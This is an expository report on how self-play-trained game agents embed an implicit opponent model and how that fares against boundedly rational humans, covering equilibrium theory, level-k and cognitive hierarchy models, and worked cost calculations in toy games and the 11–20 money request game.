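# Self-trained agents and boundedly rational humans: the cost of a wrong opponent model

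## Games, best responses and training by self-play

Self-play trains a program by having it play a game with copies of itself, using little or no data from people. It has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, but a program trained this way can make a poor partner. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested a self-trained bot for Hanabi, a card game in which all the players are on one team. The bot averaged 23.99 points out of 25 with its own copy but 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, and 85% of the games with people ended early because the team had used up its three lives.

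Twenty games is a small sample, and the club members were not experts. Still, the same people averaged 15.75 with a second bot, whose training discouraged arbitrary signals, so their skill cannot explain the whole gap. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a larger test, which used stand-ins for human Hanabi players built from about 100,000 recorded two-player games. The stand-ins averaged 22.76 when paired with copies of themselves, but only 10.16 over 1,000 games with a plain self-trained agent. Both sides know how to play Hanabi, but they score poorly together because of what each expects of the other, which game theory can describe exactly.

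### Games and equilibria

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definitions that researchers still use. A game has a set of players, and each player has a list of pure strategies, complete plans for every situation that may come up. A payoff function gives each player a number for each combination of pure strategies. A mixed strategy puts a probability on each pure strategy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Its payoff is the average over these random choices.

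In this report, the counterpart is the other player, who may be a rival, a partner or a bit of both. The first player's average payoff from using strategy x when the counterpart uses y is u(x, y). A best response to y is any x that maximizes u(x, y). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy is one player's part of such a set. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their strategies.

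How far the players' interests agree sorts games into three classes:

- In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess.
- In a common-payoff game all players receive the same score, as in Hanabi.
- In a mixed-motive game interests overlap in part, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

The prisoner's dilemma, the standard mixed-motive example, shows that a stable equilibrium can be bad for every player. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which two prisoners each confess or lie. If both lie, they serve two years each, and if both confess, they serve seven. If only one confesses, he serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing saves a year whatever the other prisoner does (one instead of two, or seven instead of eight), so in the only equilibrium both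 confess and serve seven years, although both would serve only two if they both lied.

### The self-play loop

A self-trained agent typically starts with random moves. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays many games, with copies of itself in the other seats.
2. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that choices which led to higher payoffs become likelier.
3. The adjusted agent takes over the copies' seats, and the loop starts again.

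Zhang and colleagues include past versions of an agent among the copies it trains against, and rock-paper-scissors shows why a designer might want them. An agent that favours rock and trains only against its latest copy learns to play paper. The next copy favours paper, so the agent learns scissors, and then it returns to rock. To avoid this cycle, OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can forget how to handle other opponents.

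If the loop converges, so that no further change would improve the agent's results against its copy, each side is a best response to the other and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The loop does not select among equilibria by how well the agent would perform with outsiders. In a common-payoff game, it searches for the pair of strategies that scores highest together, and that pair may rely on conventions that only the two copies share.

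### An opponent model that nobody wrote

Training in this loop gives the agent an expectation about how other players behave, even though no programmer specifies one. The agent learns to value each move by the average payoff that followed it in training, and that average depends on how often the counterpart made each possible reply. Because the counterparts in training were all copies of the agent, every value it learned depends on how the copies played.

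Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. When an agent plays with a copy of itself, the hint is valuable because the copy plays the card. A person who takes "red" to be a remark about red cards does something else, so the value the agent learned for the hint is wrong. The agent behaves as though it assumes the other player is like itself.

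The term opponent model covers any such expectation, explicit or implied by training, about partners as well as rivals. Some agents adjust during a game to what their counterpart has done, but they also learned those adjustments by playing copies of themselves. More computing power does not remove the problem. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case, since an agent that learned to communicate from scratch, only with itself, would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

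### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In two-player zero-sum games, a wrong expectation does much less harm. *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Roth, 2026) explains why with a toy election. The first candidate campaigns on either the economy or society, and the second on either morality or tax cuts. The numbers are the first candidate's payoffs, and the second candidate's payoffs are their negatives.

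| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | 3 | −1 |
| **Society** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the first candidate picks Economy with probability p and must announce p in advance. The first candidate's expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against Morality and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Tax cuts. The rival will choose the issue that gives the first candidate less, so the first candidate does best by making the two payoffs equal, which happens at p = 3/7 and gives 1/7. If the second candidate has to announce first, the same reasoning leads to Morality with probability 2/7, and the first candidate's expected payoff is again 1/7. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in every finite two-player zero-sum game, this payoff is the same whichever player announces first. It is called the value of the game, v.

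The minimax guarantee follows in a few lines. Take an equilibrium (x\*, y\*). Since y\* is a best response to x\*, and since the counterpart gains only what the first player loses, y\* already pushes the first player's payoff as low as it will go against x\*. Any other strategy, brilliant or foolish, leaves the first player at least as well off:

u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) = v, for every y.

A self-trained agent that has reached an equilibrium can be completely wrong about its human opponent and still get at least v on average. In a balanced game, where v is zero, it will not lose in expectation. Bakhtin and colleagues add that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. In very large games, though, agents reach an equilibrium only approximately, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

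The guarantee is a minimum, and the agent may earn no more than that. A first candidate who plays the 3/7 mixture against a rival who always picks Morality earns 1/7, but would earn 3 by always picking Economy. The rival loses nothing by always picking Morality against the mixture. A corollary in lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) explains why: every action that a player's equilibrium strategy uses with positive probability yields exactly v against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The agent can earn more than v only when the rival plays an action outside that set.

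Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show what changes when the players' interests coincide. In the zero-sum tree, the agent takes the branch where it expects 3 points, the human chooses the wrong reply, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner making the right move. The partner makes the wrong one, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

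Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee. For a strategy x of the first player in a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y).

The second term is what x earns against a counterpart who knows x and best-responds to it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. A first candidate who tosses a fair coin earns 1/2 against Morality but 0 against Tax cuts, so the exploitability is 1/7 − 0 = 1/7. One who always campaigns on the economy can earn as little as −1, so the exploitability is 8/7. Because exploitability is measured against the worst possible counterpart, a highly exploitable strategy may still do very well against ordinary people who never discover its weakness. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the word slightly differently, applying it to a whole set of strategies to mean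 the most that any player could gain by switching.

### Why equilibria mix in some games and clash in others

A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but the players do not need to agree on which one to play. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that, if such a game has an equilibrium, a strategy belongs to one exactly when it maximises the payoff its player can guarantee. Each player can work out such a strategy alone. Any such strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any such strategy for the other, and all these equilibria have the same value, v. If two agents learn different equilibria in separate training runs and then play each other, each therefore still gets its equilibrium payoff.

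Nash called this property interchangeability and gave an example of a game that lacks it. Two players each choose between two options. They earn 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, and the two equilibria are equally good. But if one player chooses the first option and the other chooses the second, each is playing an equilibrium strategy and both lose 10.

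Agents trained by self-play can coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with strangers. Hu and colleagues trained agents on a game with ten levers, in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns to pull one of the nine, since they are worth more, but nothing in the game determines which. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, but agents learn to avoid it in self-play.

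The same thing happens in full-size games with no human players. One family of Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists self-play agents that score 172 with their own partner and 36 with separately trained ones on one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2. Current language models largely close this gap by writing the playing strategy as program code. The problem can also occur in zero-sum games when there are more than two players. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent trained from scratch underperformed when it played with six agents built on human data.

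### Three reasons why people depart from equilibrium

In an equilibrium, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory*, each player's choice is optimal given what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. People often fail to meet one condition or the other. Bounded rationality, a term that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, means decision-making by someone who has sensible aims but limited time, attention, memory and ability to calculate. Much, though not all, of what looks irrational in a game comes from these limits.

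One limit on human rationality is depth of reasoning. People think about what the counterpart will do, perhaps also about what the counterpart expects of them, and then stop. Level-k models count these steps. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who throws paper because beginners tend to open with rock has reasoned one step. A counterpart who expects paper and throws scissors has reasoned two. Each choice is optimal given the player's belief, but that belief may well be wrong.

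People also fail to best-respond because their choices are noisy. They slip, get tired or misread the board, and the same person may choose differently in the same position a day later. Someone with correct beliefs can still choose poorly. People make mistakes that lose little more often than ruinous ones, and quantal response models build on this pattern.

The third source is the payoffs. Game theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines it, judges outcomes by the players' own preferences. Experimenters and programmers usually write down something simpler, such as money or points, and leave out fairness, loyalty and spite. Suppose that betraying a partner who lied feels as bad to each of the two prisoners as two extra years in jail. Confessing against a partner who lies is now as bad as three years in jail instead of one, while lying means two, so lying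 becomes the best response. Confessing is still better against a partner who confesses. The game now has a second equilibrium, in which both lie, and a prisoner who plays it has made no mistake, because the error is in the payoffs that were written down.

People's limited depth of reasoning produces a pattern that an agent can learn to predict. An agent cannot foresee an individual slip, but it can avoid plans that one slip would ruin. If it treats a refusal on grounds of fairness as a slip, it will expect a correction that the person has no intention of making. Self-play does not prepare an agent for these differences, because its opponent is a copy that reasons exactly as far as the agent does, errs only in the ways the training procedure makes it err, and pursues only the payoff in the code.

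Differences in convention are a separate problem and involve no irrationality. A Hanabi player who reads a hint the way the local club does is playing a reasonable strategy that differs from the bot's. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents on level-k principles, hoping to discourage arbitrary signals, but cross-play scores stayed low. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because the same method is bound to fail in the lever game, where thinking one step further than a partner does not reveal which lever the partner will pull.

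## How people reason in strategic games

Economists use a guessing game to measure how many steps ahead people think. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins a fixed prize. In the lever game, thinking one step further than a partner did not help. In the guessing game, each extra step leads to a lower number, so a guess gives some indication of how many steps the player took.

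If everyone were perfectly rational and expected the same of everyone else, they would all choose 0. The average guess cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and guessing higher makes no sense. Players who expect everyone to see this should not guess above 44.4, which is two-thirds of 66.7. Repeating the argument indefinitely rules out every number except 0, so the game's only equilibrium is for all players to choose 0.

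Level-k models replace the endless chain with a short one that starts from a naive guess. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others. Modellers usually assume that such players pick at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. If the target is p times the average, then

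guess at level k = 50 × pᵏ.

The formula leaves out the small effect of a player's own number on the average. Each player above level 0 assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less, and chooses the best response to that.

### Guesses in the laboratory and in newspapers

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 students play the two-thirds game in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round nobody chose 0, and the mean guess was 36.73. Almost half of the guesses were close to either 33.3 or 22.2, with few in between, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. When 48 other students played with a target of half the average, the clusters moved to around 25 and 12.5, as the formula predicts.

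Another set of sessions supports the assumption that people start from 50. The target in these sessions was four-thirds of the average, so someone who starts from 50 would move up to 66.7 and then to 88.9, while someone who starts from 100, as in the equilibrium argument, would stay at 100. The median guess was 66, about one step up from 50.

In the two-thirds sessions, the best guess in the first round would have been about 25, so the students who took two steps did well and a student who played the equilibrium would have lost. Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The median guess in the four groups fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Nagel found that guesses fell mostly because students updated their starting point, not because they reasoned more deeply. Two steps remained the most common depth in every round when measured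 from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

Students with a few minutes to think and $13 at stake might not try very hard. In 1997, the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* ran the same game as a contest, giving readers one or two weeks to reply and offering prizes such as $800 or a pair of transatlantic business-class tickets. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), a working paper with a 2002 journal version, analysed about 7,900 entries. The average entry was 18.9 in the *Financial Times*, 25.5 in *Expansión* and 22.1 in *Spektrum*, and the winning numbers were 13, 17 and 14.7. Entries in all three contests peaked near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium.

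The same team fitted one statistical model to these entries and to several smaller experiments, to estimate how many people reasoned at each level:

| Players | Number | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | At or near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Newspaper and magazine readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
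| People trained in game theory or economics | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The last column includes even guesses several points above 0, and only about 13% of the readers chose the equilibrium itself. Level 0 includes every guess that fits no other category. Even so, the peaks stayed in the same places across groups, although the shares varied a great deal. Hardly anyone stopped at four or five steps, because people who saw that the chain continued followed it to the end.

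The researchers read 50 comments from *Spektrum* entrants who had described the whole argument for 0. Of these entrants, 21 submitted a number between 0 and 1, and the other 29 chose higher numbers because they doubted that everyone else would reason that far. Most of the 50 guesses were too low, and they averaged 6, less than half of the winning number.

Entrants who collected data did better. Of the 21 who reported trying the game on friends, relatives or school classes first, half submitted a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with only 14% of all entrants. One reader ran a trial contest with 150 people online, found that 14.81 would have won it, and sent in 14.2, half a point from the number that won the prize.

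### Telling level-k apart from other explanations

Someone who guesses 22.2 is not necessarily a level-2 player. They could also reach that number by ruling out guesses above 66.7 as senseless, treating the remaining numbers as equally likely and expecting an average of 33.3. A single guess may also be an accident. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, therefore gave 88 students a series of 16 games in which different ways of reasoning usually lead to different guesses. The students had a new partner in each game and got no feedback, so they could not learn from experience.

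In one of these games, the first player may guess between 100 and 900 and earns more the closer the guess is to half of the partner's. The partner may guess between 300 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the first player's guess. The first player's options work out as follows:

- At level 1, the first player expects a random partner to average 400 and guesses 200.
- At level 2, the first player expects a level-1 partner, who guesses 0.7 times 500, or 350. Half of that is 175.
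- At level 3, the first player expects a level-2 partner, who would like to guess 140 but may not go below 300. Half of 300 is 150, which is also the equilibrium guess.

Each rule produces a distinctive series of guesses across 16 such games. Of the 88 students, 43 matched one rule's guesses exactly in at least seven games: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, three at level 3 and eight at the equilibrium. So many exact matches are very unlikely to be chance, because each guess could take hundreds of different values. A stricter statistical test, which also checked whether other students' guesses described a person better than any of the rules did, assigned 58 of the 88 students to a rule. Level-k thus describes much of what people do in these games, but the researchers could not identify a rule for the other 30 students, about a third of the total.

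Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained a separate group of 148 people to play against a computer that followed a known rule. Most could work out the right guesses for any of the rules, including the equilibrium. Since the arithmetic was manageable, the untrained students who missed the equilibrium probably expected their partners to play something else, or had never thought to look for an equilibrium.

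### The cognitive hierarchy model

Level-k players have an odd view of other people. A level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2, although levels 0 and 1 are common. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Their model has two parts. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

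f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Under this formula the ratio of level k to level k − 1 is τ/k, so each further step is relatively rarer than the one before, as one would expect if memory limits reasoning. The second part concerns beliefs. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but overlooks everyone at the same level or higher. The player therefore believes that the share of level-h players is

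g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k.

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 19% higher. A level-2 player sees only the first two groups. Rescaling 22% and 33% so that they add up to 100% gives 40% and 60%, figures that Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, also give in applying the model to language models. In the two-thirds game the level-2 player therefore expects an average of

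0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40,

and guesses two-thirds of 40, or 26.7. The level-k model puts the same player at 22.2.

The two models can differ more in a game where players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for 90% of them, and entering is profitable only if there is room. A level-1 player expects half of the others to enter at random, and so enters. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone to enter and stays out, a level-3 player expects everyone to stay out and enters, and higher levels keep alternating. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 100% = 80% to enter, which leaves room, and so enters too. In experiments with entry games, the number of people who enter is close to the market's capacity even the first time they play, which fits the cognitive hierarchy's steadier prediction better.

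Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of data from guessing games and obtained a median of 1.61. They found that values between 1 and 2 account for the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for untested games. The simple Poisson formula loses little accuracy. In four of five data sets, letting the share of each level up to the seventh vary freely improved the statistical fit by less than 1%.

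The model fails in some cases, such as the two-thirds game with only two players. The lower number always wins there, so choosing 0 is best whatever the other player does. The model predicts that everyone above level 0 will see this. In experiments, people choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but far less often than the model predicts. Some people evidently fail to find the best choice even when they need no belief about the other player.

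### Noisy choice

Quantal response models allow for such failures. In the usual version, called logit, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of b),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The value of an action is the payoff that the player expects from it, given a belief about the counterpart. The parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. With three actions worth 10, 9 and 5 points, the probabilities are:

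| β | Worth 10 | Worth 9 | Worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | under 0.001% |

At β = 0 the player ignores the payoffs and chooses at random. As β grows, the choice approaches a best response. In between, the player makes mistakes, but those that lose more payoff are rarer. A value of β can be interpreted only with its unit of payoff, because counting the same money in cents instead of dollars multiplies every payoff by 100, so β must be divided by 100 to describe the same behavior.

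Players who choose noisily can have correct or incorrect beliefs about others. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, contrast this with level-k, in which players respond perfectly to beliefs that do not match what the others do. The guessing-game data count against noise as the only explanation. Costa-Gomes and Crawford point out that the guesses in Nagel's experiment form separate spikes, unlike the guesses expected under either an equilibrium with random errors or a quantal response equilibrium.

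Quantal cognitive hierarchy combines noisy choice with limited depth of reasoning. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players calculate each action's expected payoff against random play, then choose by the logit formula. Level-2 players do the same against the mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. The prediction for a population is the average of the choice probabilities at all levels, weighted by their Poisson shares. The model has only two parameters, τ and β.

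In the toy election described earlier, the first candidate campaigns on the economy or society and the second on morality or tax cuts. Against a rival who picks at random, the first candidate's expected payoff is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 from Economy and (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 from Society. With β = 1, the logit formula turns this difference into an 82% chance that a level-1 first candidate picks Economy. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 second candidate expects Economy with probability 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 82%, or 69%. Morality then has an expected payoff of −1.45 and Tax cuts 0.38, so this candidate picks Tax cuts 86% of the time. In equilibrium, the first candidate would pick Economy 43% of the time and the second would pick Tax cuts 71% of the time. The largest departure from equilibrium is the level-1 candidate's preference for Economy. Economy looks better to someone who treats the rival as random because its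 payoff can be as high as 3, but in equilibrium the rival picks Tax cuts often enough that Economy and Society have the same expected payoff.

How much the noise improves the fit depends on the game. Camerer and colleagues found only a small improvement in most of the games they studied. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) nonetheless call quantal cognitive hierarchy the best two-parameter model for predicting how people behave in unfamiliar strategic situations.

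### Whether people have a fixed level

An agent that measures a person's level in one game may not be able to rely on it in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, examined whether individual levels carry over between games. According to Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, that study found levels mostly consistent within one family of similar games but not across families. This is compatible with the narrow range of τ that Camerer and colleagues report, since an average can hold steady while individual levels change. A population's average depth is therefore a safer basis for prediction than a single person's level in some other game.

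A low level can also reflect a low opinion of the other players. The *Spektrum* readers who explained why the answer should be 0 and then submitted a higher number understood the reasoning. Experimenters have tried to separate ability from opinion by changing the opponent. Halevy and colleagues mention an experiment by Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman (2012), who manipulated what participants believed about their opponents' reasoning. If someone's guess changes with the opponent, it does not directly measure that person's ability.

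Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, approached the question without describing the opponent. They have people play two versions of a game that differ only in the labels on the opponent's actions. An opponent who follows any method, rational or not, will choose differently labelled actions in the two versions. A participant who thinks the opponent has no method will expect the same behaviour in both and repeat their choice. A participant who changes their choice must have thought about the opponent's reasoning. If the change is not the one a rational opponent would call for, that participant does not trust the opponent to be rational.

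At least 60% of the participants fell into this last group. They earned more on average than the others, so their distrust may well have been justified. Friedenberg and Kneeland compare them to a lawyer who has learned from earlier cases not to count on the opposing lawyer to behave rationally. Limited ability cannot explain where most of these participants stopped reasoning.

Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy also assume that players believe their opponents think less deeply than they themselves do, an assumption that Halevy and colleagues set out to test. The models cannot represent a beginner who believes a chess master thinks more deeply, because a player who could reproduce the master's reasoning would already reason as deeply as the master.

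In each of the experiment's two main games, participants chose an action and then stated how much playing the game was worth to them. In the first game, the opponent has an action that is best whatever the participant does, so anyone who trusts the opponent to be rational can predict it. The researchers designed the second game so that people who reason as the models describe and believe the opponent is rational must value it more than the first. Someone who expects a cleverer opponent but cannot tell what that opponent will do may prefer the first game, because the opponent's best action is obvious.

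About half of the choices did not fit the models, and the share rose to 64% among people who believed their opponent was rational. These figures are conservative because Halevy and colleagues let level-1 players follow almost any sensible rule based on their own payoffs, rather than requiring them to respond to random play, and used two control games to rule out other reasons for the preference.

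Each participant faced both an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics. If stronger opponents push people out of step-by-step reasoning, more participants should abandon it against the doctoral student. About 12% abandoned it only against the doctoral student, 16% abandoned it only against the undergraduate, and 72% reasoned the same way against both. In these games, the opponent's education made little consistent difference to whether people reasoned as the models describe.

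### Level 0 and machine-learned predictors

Level 0 is the weakest part of these models. Camerer and colleagues call random choice at this level a placeholder. Some games have a more natural starting point, such as 20 in the 11–20 money request game. A mistake about level 0 affects every higher level, since each responds to the levels below it.

Researchers can instead learn level 0 from records of human play. The result is a human model, which is any predictor of how people will act, usually one trained on such records. In 2016, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet, which keeps the hierarchy of levels but replaces random choice at level 0 with a neural network. It predicted human choices much better than the two-parameter model. Surprisingly, it worked best with the higher levels switched off. Either people do not reason in steps, or the network meant to represent level 0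 was also capturing their strategic reasoning.

d'Eon and colleagues proved that it could be doing exactly that. They found settings for the network with which it identifies the action that could bring the opponent the highest payoff and then chooses a noisy best response to it. Their own version, ElementaryNet, prevents this. For each outcome of the game, it compresses the two players' payoffs into a single number before the network processes them. With only that number to work from, the network cannot predict the opponent's choice from the opponent's payoffs and then respond on the basis of the player's own.

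They compared the models on 26,553 choices that people made in 366 games, taken from 12 earlier studies. In each of 50 repetitions, they held back a random fifth of the games for testing, so the models had to predict play in games they had not seen. The measure of error was the squared difference between the predicted and the actual share of people choosing each action. The comparison produced several findings:

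- ElementaryNet with the higher levels added was far more accurate than quantal cognitive hierarchy with a random level 0. It was statistically indistinguishable from the best version of GameNet.
- ElementaryNet without the higher levels was significantly worse than the two-parameter model.
- A network that saw only the player's own payoffs at level 0 did little better than the two-parameter model, even with the higher levels in place.
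- Allowing one level above level 0, or three, or a Poisson spread of levels made little difference.

Step-by-step reasoning therefore helps explain what people do, and a large network that cannot represent it does worse than a small model with two well-chosen parameters. The small model is less reliable for estimating how many people reason strategically. It placed 33% of people at level 0 when that level was defined as random play, but more than 70% when the level-0 behaviour was learned. Much of what looks like shallow or noisy strategic reasoning may be a rule of thumb that takes some account of the other player's payoffs, for instance by favouring outcomes that are good for both, without trying to predict the other player's move.

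The extra accuracy requires more data. Even with thousands of choices to learn from, GameNet became less accurate as d'Eon and colleagues added layers, probably because it was overfitting the training games. A designer with a few dozen observations of a new game may do better fitting only τ and β. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed another approach, which keeps the quantal response formula but uses a neural network to set its parameters. ElementaryNet also covers only games in which two players each choose once, at the same time. d'Eon and colleagues expect it to be difficult to extend to games with several moves, chance or hidden information, because researchers first need a convincing definition of non-strategic behaviour in such games.

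## What a wrong model of the other player costs

Researchers score a human model by how closely its predictions match what people do. An agent that has to choose a move needs a different measure, which is how much payoff it loses by acting on a wrong prediction. As before, u(x, y) is the agent's average payoff from strategy x when the counterpart plays y. If y is how the counterpart really plays, the cost of a wrong model is

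cost(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − u(x, y).

The cost of a wrong opponent model is what the best response to the other player's real behaviour would earn, minus what the agent's chosen strategy earns. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the agent chooses a best response, even if its model is wrong. A wrong model does harm only if it leads the agent to a worse strategy, so a badly wrong prediction can be harmless and a slightly wrong one can cause a large loss.

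The first term is hard to observe with real people. In experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues estimated it by training an agent directly with the simulated human partner later used to score all the agents. Even this agent scored lower than two copies of a self-trained agent playing together, because the simulated human was a weaker player. A wrong model did not cause that part of the shortfall, since knowing the partner perfectly would not have removed it.

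### Cost and exploitability

The payoff an agent loses through a wrong model of the other player depends on the player it actually meets, whereas its exploitability depends on the worst one it could meet. The two can differ widely, as in the toy election. The level-2 second candidate in the quantal cognitive hierarchy example picks Tax cuts 86% of the time and Morality otherwise. Against this rival, Economy earns 0.14 × 3 − 0.86 = −0.44 and Society earns 0.14 × (−2) + 0.86 = 0.58.

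| First candidate's strategy | Payoff against this rival | Cost | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Always Society | 0.58 | 0 | 2.14 |
| Always Economy | −0.44 | 1.02 | 1.14 |

Always choosing Society is the best response to this rival, but it is also the most exploitable of the three strategies. A rival who noticed it would switch to Morality and reduce the first candidate's payoff to −2. The equilibrium mixture is safe against every rival, but it earns 0.44 less against this one than always choosing Society. A first candidate who believes the rival picks at random will always choose Economy and earn 1.02 less than with Society.

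In a two-player zero-sum game, the cost of playing an equilibrium strategy has a ceiling. The strategy earns at least the value of the game, v, so its cost against y is at most

max over x′ of u(x′, y) − v,

which is the exploitability of the counterpart's own strategy. An equilibrium player therefore misses out on a lot only when the counterpart plays in a way that someone could punish heavily.

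### The 11–20 game, request by request

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game in which the cost of reasoning too far is easy to calculate. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. In level-k terms, the natural starting point is to ask for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

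The game has no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed request. In the mixed equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 must earn the same average amount, which is 20 because asking for 20 can never win the bonus. Asking for 19 earns an average of 20 only if 5% of players ask for 20. Asking for 18 does so only if 10% ask for 19, and the share rises by five points with each lower request until it reaches 25% at 16. The remaining 25% ask for 15.

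The researchers had 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University play the game once, before any of them had studied game theory. Against a player drawn from this group, a request of r earns on average

r + 20 × (share of students who asked for r + 1).

Since 30% of the students asked for 18, asking for 17 earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23. The same calculation for every request gives:

| Request | Equilibrium share | Students' share | Average payoff | Cost |
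|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 | 2.6 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 6% | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| 13 | 0% | 3% | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| 11 | 0% | 4% | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The equilibrium mixture earns 20.33 on average against the students, 2.67 less than the best response. Nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from requests for 15, which make up a quarter of the mixture and pay off only against someone who asks for 16, as few students did.

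An agent that expects the other player to ask for 17 will ask for 16, one step too deep, and lose only 0.6. An agent that expects 16 will ask for 15 and lose 6.8, about two and a half times as much as the equilibrium mixture loses. Reasoning too little loses less, because a player who makes a high request receives the full amount whatever the other player does. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the game to eight language models from early 2024, and the most advanced of them mostly asked for 19 or 20. Against the students, those requests would have earned about 20, close to what the equilibrium mixture earns.

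A wrong belief can also cost nothing here. Someone who is certain that the other player will ask for 18 is wrong 70% of the time, but asks for 17, which is the best response anyway. But the order of 17 and 16 is less secure than the position of 15, because 16 would have been the best request if just two of the students who asked for 18 had asked for 17 instead.

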